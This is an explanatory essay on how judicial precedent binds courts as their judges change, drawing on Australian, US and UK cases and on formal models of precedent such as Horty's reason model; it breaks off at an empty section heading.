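# How precedent carries a court's commitments when its judges change

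## Precedent, and the difference between a court and its judges

A precedent is an earlier court decision that judges use to settle a later case. These decisions make up much of the law in countries whose legal systems descend from England's, including the United States and Australia. The judges who made them retire or die, but the court continues with new judges, and the public expects it to stand by its past decisions. Gentithes (2009), in *In Defense of Stare Decisis*, described the US Supreme Court as a body with a "transitory membership" and argued that respect for its past decisions assures citizens that its rulings are more than the whims of its current judges.

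### How several votes become one ruling

A single judge usually runs a trial. In higher courts, several judges hear a case, up to seven in the High Court of Australia and nine in the US Supreme Court. Lawyers call the judges who sit on a court or a case the bench. Each judge votes on who should win, and the majority's vote becomes the court's judgment, the order that the parties must obey.

Judges who agree on a result may disagree on the reasons for it. In the US Supreme Court, one judge on the winning side usually drafts an opinion, which becomes the opinion of the court if more than half of the bench joins it. A judge who accepts the result but not the reasoning concurs in the judgment only, and a judge on the losing side may write a dissent. Heydon (2006), then a judge of the High Court of Australia, recalled in *Inaugural Sir Harry Gibbs Memorial Oration* that Australian judges of the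 1970s more often wrote one opinion each. Readers then had to work out what a majority had agreed on.

A court can decide a case without a majority of its judges agreeing on a rule. In *Viro v The Queen* (1978) the High Court had to decide how a trial judge should direct a jury when someone accused of murder claims self-defence. Three of the seven judges favoured one set of directions. The other four disagreed with it but could not agree on another. Justice Harry Gibbs, one of the four, gave up the view he preferred and backed the three, because trial judges needed to know what the Court had decided. The problem also arises when the judges divide equally, as they did in a 1928 case that the High Court declined to follow in 1935. The 1928 case had a winner, and every judge in it had reasons, but it left no rule for later judges. Springall, in *Stare Decisis as Applied by the High Court to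 Its Previous Decisions*, traces a line of cases that give such decisions little authority.

### The working vocabulary

*Stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided, is the practice of following earlier rulings because a court made them, even when the later judge thinks them wrong. Gibbs did this early in his time on the High Court. He had been the only judge to dissent on whether a court registrar could exercise a certain power, but when the same issue came back in *Knight v Knight* he wrote, "I could not agree with the conclusion but I am bound by the decision".

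Michael Sloane, in a paper for the Australian Senate, gives a looser definition, in which a court follows its previous decisions unless they conflict with a higher court's decision or are "wrong in law". Read literally, the last exception cancels the rule, because it lets a judge drop any ruling she thinks wrong.

Under *vertical precedent*, a higher court's rulings bind the courts below it. The federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana must apply Supreme Court decisions whether or not its own judges like them. Under *horizontal precedent*, a court's earlier rulings bind that same court, as when the Supreme Court considers a ruling it made four years before. A higher court can enforce vertical precedent by reversing the lower court. A country's top court has no court above it, so its horizontal precedent depends on the restraint of its own judges. According to the summary at the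 head of a 1914 High Court of Australia case, the Court is not bound by its previous decisions but will review one only when it is "manifestly wrong". Justice Keith Aickin complained in 1977 that, without explanation, the phrase suggests a subjective standard that hardly separates one opinion from another.

The *holding* is the part of a ruling that binds later judges. In the 2020 abortion case *June Medical Services v. Russo*, the holding was that Louisiana's law requiring doctors who perform abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital is unconstitutional (SCOTUSblog, *June Medical Services LLC v. Russo*, 2020). A *dictum* is a remark that was not necessary to the result and does not bind later judges. If an opinion in that case had added that a rule about the width of clinic corridors would also be unconstitutional, that remark would have been a dictum, because no one had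 challenged such a rule. Judges disagree about which parts of a ruling are binding. In a 2023 dissent reprinted in Hearsay's *To Neglect Legal Reasoning and Considered Dicta as Precedent is Wrong, Wrong*, Justice James Edelman of the High Court counted as precedent both the reasoning necessary to a result and "seriously considered" dicta.

A court *overrules* an earlier ruling when it declares that the ruling is no longer law. It *distinguishes* the ruling when it declines to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The High Court of Australia has done both to one of its own rulings. In 1955 it held that the constitutional protection for interstate trade did not cover a carrier who took mainland fruit from a port in northern Tasmania to Hobart. Two years later it distinguished that case and protected a trader driving his own mainland fruit from a Tasmanian port to Launceston,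 reasoning that his journey had really begun at a Melbourne market. In 1974 it overruled the 1955 decision.

### When a ruling carries a commitment

Most old rulings stay in force, but their survival alone is poor evidence that precedent affects judges' decisions. Precedent carries a court's commitment only when a judge who would have decided otherwise follows the ruling because the court made it.

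A court's rulings can also stay consistent simply because its new judges agree with the old ones. Suppose a judge retires and the replacement reads the constitution exactly as the retired judge did. The earlier ruling stands, and the law reports show the same continuity as if the new judge had followed precedent, but the new judge would have voted that way even if the earlier case had never happened. This continuity lasts only until a judge who disagrees joins the court.

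Habit is harder to distinguish from keeping a commitment. A judge may apply last year's ruling out of habit, without asking whether it is right. Such a judge has no contrary view to set aside, and would copy a mistaken textbook summary just as readily. A judge who keeps a commitment follows the ruling despite having examined it and concluded that it is wrong.

Outsiders cannot see what a judge would have decided without the precedent. A judge's stated reason may hide another. A judge who silently disagrees with a ruling but follows it looks like one who agrees, so any count of judges who follow rulings they disagree with is probably too low. The best examples are judges who dissented from a ruling and later voted to keep it.

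### June Medical

In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that required doctors who perform abortions to have the right to admit patients to a nearby hospital. Chief Justice John Roberts joined the dissent. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh took their seats before a challenge to an almost identical Louisiana law reached the Court. According to Stanford Law School's *Retaining Stare Decisis in June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), many observers expected the Court, with its new members, to discard the 2016 ruling.

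On 29 June 2020 the Court struck down the Louisiana law by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for himself and three others, and Roberts supplied the fifth vote, as Anthony Kennedy had in 2016 before he left the Court. In a passage that LexBlog reproduces, Roberts wrote that he continued "to believe that the case was wrongly decided", but that the question now was whether to adhere to it. He reasoned that Louisiana's law burdened access to abortion as severely as the Texas law had, and for the same reasons, so it had to fall as well. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh dissented.

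The Court upheld its 2016 outcome by five votes to four, about as clear a pass as possible on this test, but in the same decision five of the nine justices rejected the method behind that outcome. Breyer's opinion weighed the law's benefits against its burdens, as the Court had done in 2016. Roberts rejected the weighing and relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 ruling that he read as requiring courts to consider only whether a law puts a substantial obstacle in a woman's way. The four dissenters rejected the weighing too. Josh Blackman, a law professor, quotes Kavanaugh's count of five justices against the cost-benefit standard.

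When no opinion has a majority, American courts follow *Marks v. United States* (1977), under which later judges are bound by the narrowest ground among the judges who voted for the result. Blackman read Roberts's opinion as the narrowest, which would mean that the view of one judge out of nine controls.

Critics thought Roberts had followed precedent in name only. Ziegler (2020), in *Upholding Precedent While Rewriting It in June Medical Services v. Russo*, objected that he felt free to rewrite the precedents he claimed to respect. Dorf on Law's *Two Cheers for the Roberts Concurrence in the Judgment in June Medical* (2020) raised the related concern that a judge willing to read the 2016 holding narrowly could later profess to follow *Casey* while treating it as a ruling only about husband notification. These objections weaken only part of the example, because Roberts still voted for an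 outcome he thought wrong and gave the earlier decision as his reason. He carried forward the Court's answer about one kind of law, but not the method by which it had reached that answer. Even the answer lasted only until 2022, when the Court overruled *Casey*.

### Queensland v Commonwealth

A less famous Australian case is in some ways a better example. In 1973 the federal government proposed a law giving the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory two senators each, with full voting rights, and Parliament passed it in 1974. Under section 7 of the constitution, the Senate is "composed of senators for each State", and a territory is not a state. But section 122 lets Parliament allow a territory representation in either house on whatever terms it thinks fit. In 1975 the High Court upheld the law by four to three, with Chief Justice Garfield Barwick, Gibbs and Justice Ninian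 Stephen dissenting.

In September 1976 Justice Edward McTiernan, one of the four, left the Court and Aickin replaced him. Queensland and Western Australia then challenged the law again. Heydon says they did so because McTiernan had gone and people thought Aickin was likely to side with the old minority. Sloane adds that remarks by Barwick in another case appeared to encourage the attempt.

Aickin did take the minority's view of the constitution, so four of the seven judges now thought the law invalid. The court still upheld it by five to two, because two of those four voted to uphold it.

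| Judge | View of the Senate law, 1975 | View of the Senate law, 1977 | Vote on the 1975 ruling, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McTiernan | valid | (had left) | – |
| Mason | valid | valid | keep |
| Jacobs | valid | valid | keep |
| Murphy | valid | valid | keep |
| Gibbs | invalid | invalid | keep |
| Stephen | invalid | invalid | keep |
| Barwick | invalid | invalid | overrule |
| Aickin | (not yet appointed) | invalid | overrule |
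| Total | 4–3 valid | 4–3 invalid | 5–2 keep |

The votes of Gibbs and Stephen saved the ruling. It needed four votes and had three from Mason, Jacobs and Murphy, so either Gibbs or Stephen could have saved it alone. If both had voted on their own reading of the constitution, it would have fallen by four to three. The votes of Mason, Jacobs and Murphy provide no evidence about precedent in this case, because these judges were repeating opinions they already held (loyalty to one's own past opinions is called personal precedent).

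Gibbs reasoned that no judge may proceed "as though the pages of the law reports were blank", and that a change in the Court's membership could not justify reopening a case. He added that the 1975 bench had overlooked no relevant argument or authority, and that Territory senators had been elected in reliance on the ruling. Stephen also cited the senators' election, as well as the full argument that seven judges had heard on the same question only two years before. He added that different people might read the constitutional words differently.

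Not all of this is deference to the Court as author of the earlier decision, since the presence of elected senators would have been a reason for caution even if no court had ruled on them. Stephen's last point also suggests that he thought the earlier majority had got a close question wrong, not that it had blundered. The case is therefore good evidence that judges can follow precedent despite ordinary disagreement, but weaker evidence of what a judge will do when convinced that the earlier decision was a grave mistake.

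Barwick rejected all of this, writing that earlier rulings should bind the Court "only in point of conviction", and not as precedent. On that principle, an earlier ruling may inform and persuade the judges, but it stands only as long as a majority of the current bench agrees with it.

The judges who gave way in these two cases, Roberts, Gibbs and Stephen, had all sat on the earlier case and dissented. The judges who had arrived in between (Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Aickin) all voted the other way. A newcomer who defers to departed judges is harder to identify because they have no earlier dissent on record.

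### One agent, or a number of judges

Talk of a court's commitments assumes that a court can have them. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents with positions of their own. Part of their argument is a puzzle about voting. Three judges must decide whether a man owes damages, which he does only if he had a valid contract and broke it. The first judge thinks he had a valid contract and broke it. The second thinks he had a valid contract but kept it. The third thinks he did what the document forbade, but that the document was never a valid contract. Most of the judges think there was a contract and most think he broke its terms, but most also think he owes nothing. To hold consistent positions, the court must take at least one that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group's positions do not simply reflect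 what its members think.

Other writers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the collective character of courts. Frank Easterbrook argued in a 1982 article, "Ways of Criticizing the Court", that a body which decides by voting cannot guarantee consistency, so critics who fault the Supreme Court for lacking it are treating nine people as one mind. Vermeule (2003), in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, accused legal theorists of a similar mistake. Every juror can have a firm view of the defendant's guilt without the jury having one, and a policy that would be best if all judges adopted it is not necessarily one that a single judge should adopt alone. Vermeule was writing about advice on how to interpret statutes and constitutions, but the argument also applies to precedent. Even if a court might be better for always standing by its rulings, it does not follow that one judge should stand by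 them while her colleagues overrule whatever they dislike. Vermeule considered it an empirical question whether judges could sustain coordination, and he doubted that they could.

Both camps can accept the 1977 vote count and agree that Gibbs and Stephen deferred, but they differ over what the two men deferred to. If a court is an agent, they deferred to a position the High Court had taken in 1975 and still held two years later, although most of its members now thought it mistaken. If a court is only its judges, there were just four votes in 1975, one of them cast by a judge who had since left, and anyone who holds this view has to explain why his vote should still have counted.

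## What a later judge inherits from an earlier ruling

When Chief Justice Roberts voted in 2020 to strike down Louisiana's abortion law, he kept the result of the Court's 2016 ruling on a Texas law but rejected the weighing of benefits and burdens behind it. Whether he followed the precedent or only part of it depends on whether the 2016 ruling bound him to its reasoning as well as its result.

Legal theorists disagree about what a later judge inherits from an earlier ruling. Some think she inherits a rule, which she must apply much as she would apply a statute. Others think she inherits an outcome, which settles only those later cases that are at least as strong for the winning side. A more recent view is that she inherits the earlier court's ranking of the reasons it had to weigh. The choice between these views matters a good deal to a new judge who does not share the departed judges' values,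 but little to one who does, since she will mostly agree with them anyway.

### A ruling as a rule

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out in his 1987 article "Precedent" that no two cases are identical, so a later case resembles an earlier one only under some description. A ruling that a café may turn away a customer's spaniel could be about spaniels, dogs, animals or anything that bothers other customers. The wider the category, the more later cases the ruling controls. If a ruling lays down a rule, the court that makes it chooses the category, and later judges inherit that choice.

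Larry Alexander, partly in work with Emily Sherwin, has defended the strictest version of this account. Once a court has introduced a rule, the rule controls every later case within its terms unless a court with the power to overrule it does so. A judge must apply the rule even in an unforeseen case where it gives a bad answer.

*The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a household. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma, who is nine, and Max, who is twelve, and have agreed to treat each other's decisions about the children as precedents. One night Emma asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and her homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes because Emma is now nine. The next day Max asks Jack the same thing. Max has also done his chores and not finished his dinner, but Jack says no because Max has not done his homework.

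Max can complain that Jo's rule allowed children of nine or over to stay up, and he is twelve. On Alexander's account, Max is right and Jack has broken the rule.

Most legal theorists would probably side with Jack. They hold that any court may distinguish an earlier case, and that doing so rewrites the earlier rule. Here the rule becomes "children of nine or over can stay up, unless they have failed to do their homework". The argument for allowing this goes back to Aristotle, who observed that laws have to be general even where no general statement is always right. He compared the remedy to a soft lead ruler from Lesbos that bent to fit the shape of a stone.

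Jo's rule would hardly constrain Jack if he could rewrite it whenever he disliked the result. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, proposed two limits on such changes. A later court may only narrow the rule, by adding conditions to it. The narrowed rule must also give the same outcome in the case that introduced the original rule and in any other case that relied on it. Jack's homework exception meets both requirements. He could not have changed the rule to "girls can stay up", because that would include a seven-year-old girl whom Jo's rule did not cover. He also could not have required a finished dinner, because Emma had not finished hers.

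Raz lets Jack improve the rule, but only by narrowing it, and the narrower rule must still support the decision about Emma, which Jack may think Jo got wrong. These limits look arbitrary at first. Horty explains them by giving up the idea that the constraint on later judges comes from rules.

### A ruling as a ranking of reasons

In Horty's *reason model*, which develops a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, a later court inherits the earlier court's judgment about which reasons outweigh which. The building blocks are *factors*, legally relevant facts that each favour one side. The household needs only four:

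- A: the child is nine or older (favours staying up)
- C: the child has done the chores (favours staying up)
- D: the child has not finished dinner (favours bed)
- H: the child has not done the homework (favours bed)

A *reason* is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A *case* has three parts: the facts X, which are the set of all factors present; a rule R → s, where R is a reason found in X and s is the side it favours; and the outcome s. In Emma's case the facts are {A, C, D}, the rule is {A} → stay up, and the outcome is that she stays up.

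Jo's decision reveals a ranking. She let Emma stay up because of her age, although the dinner counted against it, so she must have thought that age outweighed an unfinished dinner. The general definition, for any two opposing reasons U and V, is:

The case ranks U below V (written U < V) exactly when every factor in U was present in X and favoured the losing side, and V favours the winning side and includes every factor in R.

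Emma's case therefore yields {D} < {A}. It also yields {D} < {A, C}, since a second reason for staying up cannot weaken the argument for it.

A collection of cases is inconsistent if one case ranks reason U below reason V and another ranks V below U. Under the test in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026), a court that starts from a consistent collection may decide a new case for a given reason only if adding the decision keeps the collection consistent. If no reason for one side passes this test, the court must decide for the other side.

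Suppose Max asks Jack if he can stay up on a night when Max has done his homework but neglected his chores and left his dinner. The facts are {A, D}. Jack thinks an unfinished dinner should mean bed, whatever the child's age. D is the only factor favouring bed, so a ruling for bed would have to rest on {D} and would yield {A} < {D}. But Jo's ruling has already yielded {D} < {A}, so Jack has to let Max stay up, even though he would have sent Emma to bed.

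On the night in the original story, the facts are {A, C, D, H}. Jack bases his ruling on {H}, the undone homework, which gives {A} < {H} and {A, C} < {H}. Emma had done her homework when Jo ruled, so Jo never had to compare undone homework with anything. Jack can therefore say no without contradicting Jo's ruling.

Jack is not free to give any reason he likes. If he sent Max to bed because of the dinner alone, his decision would yield {A} < {D} and contradict Jo, although the outcome for Max would be the same. In Mullins's legal example, a court has held that an airline could refuse to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, which was on a leash or in a cage, because it posed a safety or hygiene risk. Another passenger then brings an assistance dog that is also restrained and poses the same kind of risk. The court may rule for her because she needs the dog's assistance, but not because the dog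 is restrained, since the crocodile was restrained too and its owner lost.

Jack's ruling binds Jo in turn. If Emma skips her homework next week, and no new factor favours staying up, Jo must send her to bed. If Jo privately ranks age above both dinner and homework, while Jack ranks both above age, their rulings together put age above dinner and homework above age, a ranking neither parent holds. Horty's earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, describes courts as building a social ordering of reasons piece by piece in this way. A court's ordering may come from judges who left forty years ago on one question and from judges appointed last spring on another.

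One objection is that the ranking a later judge inherits depends heavily on chance. Had Emma put her request to Jack, an unfinished dinner would now outrank age in that household, and Jo would have to respect that ranking. Horty defends the method as one sensible way to combine different people's values into something they can all use, not as a way to find the best ranking. This modest claim seems about right for parents who have to settle bedtime tonight, but it is less reassuring when the first judge to rule had bad values.

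The reason model explains Raz's two limits. Horty proves that it permits the same decisions as the account that lets judges narrow a rule within those limits. A court that rewrote a rule in some other way would reverse an earlier court's ranking. The model also clearly separates distinguishing from overruling. Jack distinguishes Jo's ruling if his own is consistent with her ranking, and he would have to overrule it to reverse the ranking. Supporters of the rule account have more trouble separating the two. Mullins notes that on their view distinguishing changes the earlier rule and may be a covert form of overruling.

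### A ruling as an outcome

The *result model* gives no weight to the earlier court's stated reasons. It resembles a well-known argument by the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who tied a precedent to its important facts and outcome. Under the test in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), roughly stated, a new case must come out the same way as an old one if it has all the factors that supported the old outcome and no additional factors against that outcome.

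Under this test, Jo's ruling about Emma does not bind Jack on the night Max neglected his chores. Emma's case had two factors in favour of staying up and Max's has one, so his is weaker. Jo said that age was enough, but under the result model that remark does not bind Jack either. The table shows when Jo's ruling would oblige Jack to let a child stay up.

| The child's evening | Factors | Strict rule | Reason model | Result model |
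|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged twelve, chores done, dinner unfinished | A, C, D | must say yes | must say yes | must say yes |
| Aged twelve, chores neglected, dinner unfinished | A, D | must say yes | must say yes | may say no |
| Aged twelve, chores done, dinner unfinished, homework undone | A, C, D, H | must say yes | may say no | may say no |
| Aged eight, chores done, dinner unfinished | C, D | may say no | may say no | may say no |

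A later judge with different values has the least freedom under the strict rule, where he can decide differently only in cases outside the wording his predecessor chose. Under the reason model, he can also do so when a new fact favours the side that lost the earlier case. Under the result model, he is also free to do so whenever the new case lacks a fact that favoured the earlier winner. In practice this could give him a great deal of freedom, since a lawyer can usually find such a fact.

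On the extreme view that Horty calls the natural model, past rulings are ordinary events that a judge takes into account with everything else. Barwick's view of precedent in the 1977 Senate case comes close to that view.

Under the reason model, how tightly a ruling binds later judges also depends on how the earlier judge worded her reason. Jo cited age alone, so her ruling covers every child aged nine or over with an unfinished dinner. If she had said that Emma could stay up because Emma was nine *and* had done her chores, Jack could have sent Max to bed on the night Max neglected his. Mullins points out that, in general, the more factors a court includes in its reason, the less it constrains later courts. He also shows that if later courts could add factors to an old reason without limit, the reason model would collapse into the result model.

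The table treats the neglected chores as the absence of a reason to stay up, but Jack might say that they are a reason for bed. If so, they are a new factor on his side, and under the reason model the earlier ruling does not bind him. Mullins doubts that a missing factor always counts for the other side. In a trade secrets dispute, bribing one of the suing company's employees hurts the defendant's case, but having bribed nobody does not help it. The ranking of reasons does not settle whether an absence counts, so someone has to decide that for each factor.

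The reason model has a similar gap for new factors generally, because it takes the list of relevant factors as given. If Jack announces that rain is forecast and that rain favours bed, he can rely on it in the model as soon as someone adds rain to the list. In real disputes, judges often disagree about what belongs on the list. The High Court of Australia distinguished its 1955 ruling on mainland fruit because of a Melbourne market, and a judge who thought the market irrelevant would have found the two cases indistinguishable. So the model probably understates how much freedom a judge with different values keeps, unless the court also inherits some agreement about which facts can matter.

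Whether Roberts followed the 2016 precedent depends on which of the three accounts is right. If the Court laid down a rule that judges must weigh a law's benefits against its burdens, he failed to apply it. Under the result model he did all that the precedent required, since he thought the two laws equally burdensome and reached the same outcome. He did not violate the precedent under the reason model either, because a later ruling for the same side cannot reverse the ranking in the earlier one, whatever reason the judge gives. The complaint that he rewrote the precedent therefore rests largely on the view that the Court had bound him to a method.

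### Inheriting a contradiction

Courts make mistakes in following their own precedents, and a new bench inherits those as well. Suppose that Max, who is twelve, has one night left his dinner and not done his homework or his chores. Jack could send him to bed over the homework, but he cites only the dinner, which yields {A} < {D} and contradicts Jo's ruling about Emma. The test for a permissible decision assumes a consistent collection of cases, so if Jack and Jo applied it to this inconsistent one, no decision they could make would pass.

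Canavotto thinks real case law ordinarily contains some precedents that conflict. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, she follows a suggestion by Horty and replaces the duty to keep case law consistent with a duty to add no new inconsistency.

Her worked example also applies to the household. On a later night, all four factors are present. Jack may not send Max to bed because of the dinner alone, since that would rank the dinner above age and chores together. Emma's case ranks age and chores above the dinner, so his ruling would add a contradiction that the earlier rulings did not contain. He may send Max to bed because of the dinner and the homework together. Jo may let Max stay up because of his age and his chores, but not because of his age alone. The two contradictory precedents leave both outcomes open, but each still limits the reasons that either parent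 can give.

Canavotto proves that this holds however inconsistent the precedents are: a judge always has at least one permissible decision and never has a duty to decide both ways. The result model, at least in its simple form, does not guarantee this. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one precedent went to the plaintiff, and a second went to the defendant although the plaintiff's case was stronger than in the first. A third case then has to go to the plaintiff because of the first precedent and to the defendant because of the second.

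Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons to check for new contradictions is impractical, because ten factors on each side produce more than a million pairs. Canavotto found a shortcut that needs at most two comparisons for each past case, which makes her standard usable, at least for judges who agree on the factors. Under that standard, a new judge cannot treat one lapse by her predecessors as permission to ignore the rest of their decisions.

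### When the judges agree only on the result

The rule and reason models both start from the reason the earlier court gave. Sometimes, as in *June Medical*, no single reason has the support of a majority of the court. American lawyers then call the opinion with the most support on the winning side a *plurality opinion*. Gibbs's change of position in *Viro* spared Australian trial judges a version of this problem.

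When a majority of US Supreme Court justices agree on a result but not on a reason, later judges follow the narrowest ground for that result. The Court applied this rule in *Marks v. United States*, an obscenity case that turned on an earlier ruling. In 1966 six justices had ruled that Massachusetts could not ban the novel *Fanny Hill*, but they disagreed about why. Three of them, led by Justice William Brennan, thought a state could ban a book as obscene only if it was utterly without redeeming social value. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought a state could not ban obscene books at all. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only on hard-core pornography. In 1973 the Court adopted a test that made convictions easier. The defendants in *Marks* went on trial after that change for things they had done before it, so the Court had to decide what the law had been between 1966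 and 1973. It held that Brennan's position had been the law because it was the narrowest ground for the 1966 result.

The reasoning works well for Brennan, Black and Douglas. Black and Douglas would have protected every book, including those that Brennan's test protected, so five of the nine justices would side with the publisher in any future case where the test did. In that sense the Court had a commitment, even though only three justices had written it down. The reasoning works less well for Stewart, because hard-core pornography, which he would not have protected, might have some small social value and so pass Brennan's test, but the majority did not need his vote.

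Without that kind of overlap, the search for the narrowest ground can fail. After *June Medical*, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether Roberts's opinion controlled. Sometimes the reasons on the winning side do not overlap at all, as in the example of three judges and a contract that List and Pettit use. The example comes from the American scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who call it the *doctrinal paradox*.

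| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did the man break its terms? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The man pays nothing if the judges vote on the outcome, but he pays if they vote on each question and apply the law to the answers. Courts normally vote on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager proposed that when the two methods give different results, the judges should discuss which to use and take a separate vote on it.

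One judge on the winning side thinks the man kept the contract, and another thinks there was no contract to keep. A majority of the court rejected each of these grounds. Under *Marks*, a later judge follows the narrowest ground supporting the judgment, but neither ground here is narrower than the other, so the rule doesn't identify one to follow.

Suppose another man signs the same document and does the same thing. The third judge has retired, and his replacement agrees with the first judge on both questions. If she votes on her own view, the second man pays damages although the first man, on identical facts, did not. If she follows precedent, he owes nothing, but she cannot say that the court has held the document invalid or such conduct to be no breach. She has inherited only an outcome for people in this position. If a third man breaks the contract so plainly that even the second judge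 would have called it a breach, the old ruling gives her no reason to rule in his favor.

This is roughly what we would expect under the result model. A court whose judges share no reason for their decision can still record it in Horty's terms by listing every factor that favoured the winner, as though the court had relied on all of them. Mullins identifies this as the reading that constrains later judges least, and under it the reason model matches the result model. The fit is imperfect because, as Mullins also points out, the reason model goes straight from factors to an outcome, while real legal reasoning often passes through intermediate questions, such as whether a contract was valid. The doctrinal paradox arises from those questions.

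In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the US Supreme Court reached a result that conflicted with the views of majorities of its own justices. Oregon juries had convicted three men by votes of eleven to one and ten to two. Four justices thought the Sixth Amendment did not require unanimous juries in any criminal trial, four thought it required them in both federal and state trials, and Justice Lewis Powell thought it required them only in federal trials. Five justices therefore believed that the amendment required unanimity in federal trials, and eight believed that it demanded the same of the states as of the federal government. Together, those two majority views would have overturned the convictions, but the Court upheld them by five votes to four.

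For almost fifty years, federal juries had to be unanimous and state juries did not, a distinction only Powell had accepted. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court ruled that state juries must be unanimous too, but the justices disagreed about whether *Apodaca* was a binding precedent. Gorsuch, writing on this point for himself and two others, said it was not, because one justice could not commit the Court to a theory that the rest had rejected. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Court had at least decided in *Apodaca* that convictions by non-unanimous state juries could stand.

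Gorsuch and Alito were partly talking about different things. Gorsuch was right that the Court had never adopted Powell's theory, which was at most Powell's own commitment. But five justices in *Apodaca* had voted to uphold the convictions, and a later defendant convicted by ten votes to two in Oregon was in the same position as one of the men who had lost. On the result model, Alito had the stronger argument, and the Court had to overrule *Apodaca* before it could rule for that defendant.

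## Who has the power to overrule

When a court always sits as a whole, it takes no more votes to undo a ruling than to make it. A majority of the nine justices was enough to decide *Apodaca* in 1972 and to overrule it in *Ramos* in 2020. A five-to-four ruling is therefore in danger as soon as someone who disagrees with it replaces one of the five. Many other courts hear cases in panels and have rules that make a ruling harder to undo than to make. The House of Lords went further and, for most of the twentieth century, denied itself the power to overrule its own decisions.

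### The House of Lords

Until 2009 the United Kingdom's highest court was a committee of the House of Lords, staffed by professional judges known as Law Lords. In *London Street Tramways v London County Council*, decided in 1898, Lord Halsbury held that it was "not competent" for the House to rehear a question it had recently decided. From then on only Parliament could change a rule that the House had laid down. According to Reed (2023), in *Departing from Precedent*, the Law Lords accepted that this would cause hardship in some cases. They thought that hardship was better than what Halsbury called the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question.

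Under such a rule, new judges cannot overrule an old decision, however many of them think it wrong. The Law Lords instead strained to distinguish rulings they did not want to follow, which Reed, who became President of the UK Supreme Court in 2020, describes as "judicial gymnastics". Lord Reid, a leading Law Lord of the period, later objected that distinguishing cases on poor grounds itself damaged the certainty that the 1898 rule was supposed to protect.

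The rule ended on 26 July 1966. Before the House gave its judgments that day, the Lord Chancellor, Gardiner (1966), read out what lawyers call the Practice Statement on behalf of himself and the Law Lords. They would continue to treat the House's past decisions as "normally binding" but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

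No statute had imposed the 1898 rule, so later Law Lords could drop it without one. The Law Lords of 1898 could bind their successors only as long as those successors accepted the rule.

### How the UK Supreme Court has used the power

The Supreme Court, which replaced the Law Lords in 2009, took over the Practice Statement. In *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, Burrows (2024) counted fourteen cases in which the House of Lords had explicitly used the Statement to overrule, about one every three years. The first appears to have been a 1972 case about a six-year-old boy injured when he strayed through a broken fence onto a live electric railway. Under a 1929 ruling, occupiers owed trespassers no duty of care. The Law Lords overruled it and found the railway at fault.

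The Supreme Court is probably less inclined than the House of Lords was to announce that it is overruling a precedent, but not much more reluctant to do so. By March 2024 it had explicitly used the power only three times. However, Burrows, himself a Supreme Court justice, also gives examples of rulings that each court overruled without mentioning the Practice Statement. Adding five such cases for each court gives at least nineteen overrulings in 43 years for the House and at least eight in about fourteen years for the Supreme Court. These figures are rough because Burrows was not trying to list every case. Another scholar, Alan Paterson, puts the House's open uses of the power at almost 25.

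The UK Supreme Court has twelve justices and usually hears a case with five of them. The first reason for a larger panel listed in its *Panel numbers criteria* is a request to depart from an earlier decision. In practice at least seven justices then sit, but Tomlinson, Rylatt and Fairgrieve (2016) point out in *And Then There Were Eleven* that the Court may lawfully sit in any odd number from three to eleven.

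Burrows says the larger panel prevents the accusation that one group of five lacks the legitimacy to overrule another. In a 1972 case, Lord Pearson described the danger of letting one majority overrule another when the law is unclear and each has chosen a reasonable reading. A third majority could then restore the first reading, and no decision would ever be final. In a court that sits in panels, this could happen even if no judge retired.

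A panel of seven justices does not remove the danger, since four of them, only a third of the Court, can outvote the other three. Burrows would therefore have the Court overrule a decision only if it is clearly wrong, and tend not to do so unless the panel is unanimous. The larger panel also depends on someone asking for it. In 2018 five justices overruled a 2007 decision about the interest due on wrongly collected tax, although neither side had asked them to. The ruling saved the tax authority about £4–5 billion. Burrows, one of the tax authority's lawyers in that case, has doubts about the result because he found the overruled view plausible.

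On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*, its 2014 decision about the care of adults who lack the mental capacity to choose where they live. The 2014 majority had held that such adults are deprived of their liberty, and are therefore entitled to legal safeguards, if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. In 2026 seven justices unanimously held that this test was wrong and found six errors in the majority's approach. According to the Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights, whose case law the 2014 majority had been interpreting, had never adopted such a test.

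Of the seven justices who sat in 2014, only Lord Hodge was on the 2026 panel, and he had dissented in 2014 over two of the three adults, so nobody on the panel had to give up a view he had helped to make law. Much depended on the old test. The Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that it had led to a dramatic rise in applications to authorise care arrangements, and that three charities called its loss "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* notes that the new ruling took effect immediately. The enlarged panel makes it unlikely that the outcome was an accident of which justices were sitting, but it did not protect the 2014 ruling from the effect of twelve years of retirements.

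### Panels that must ask a larger body

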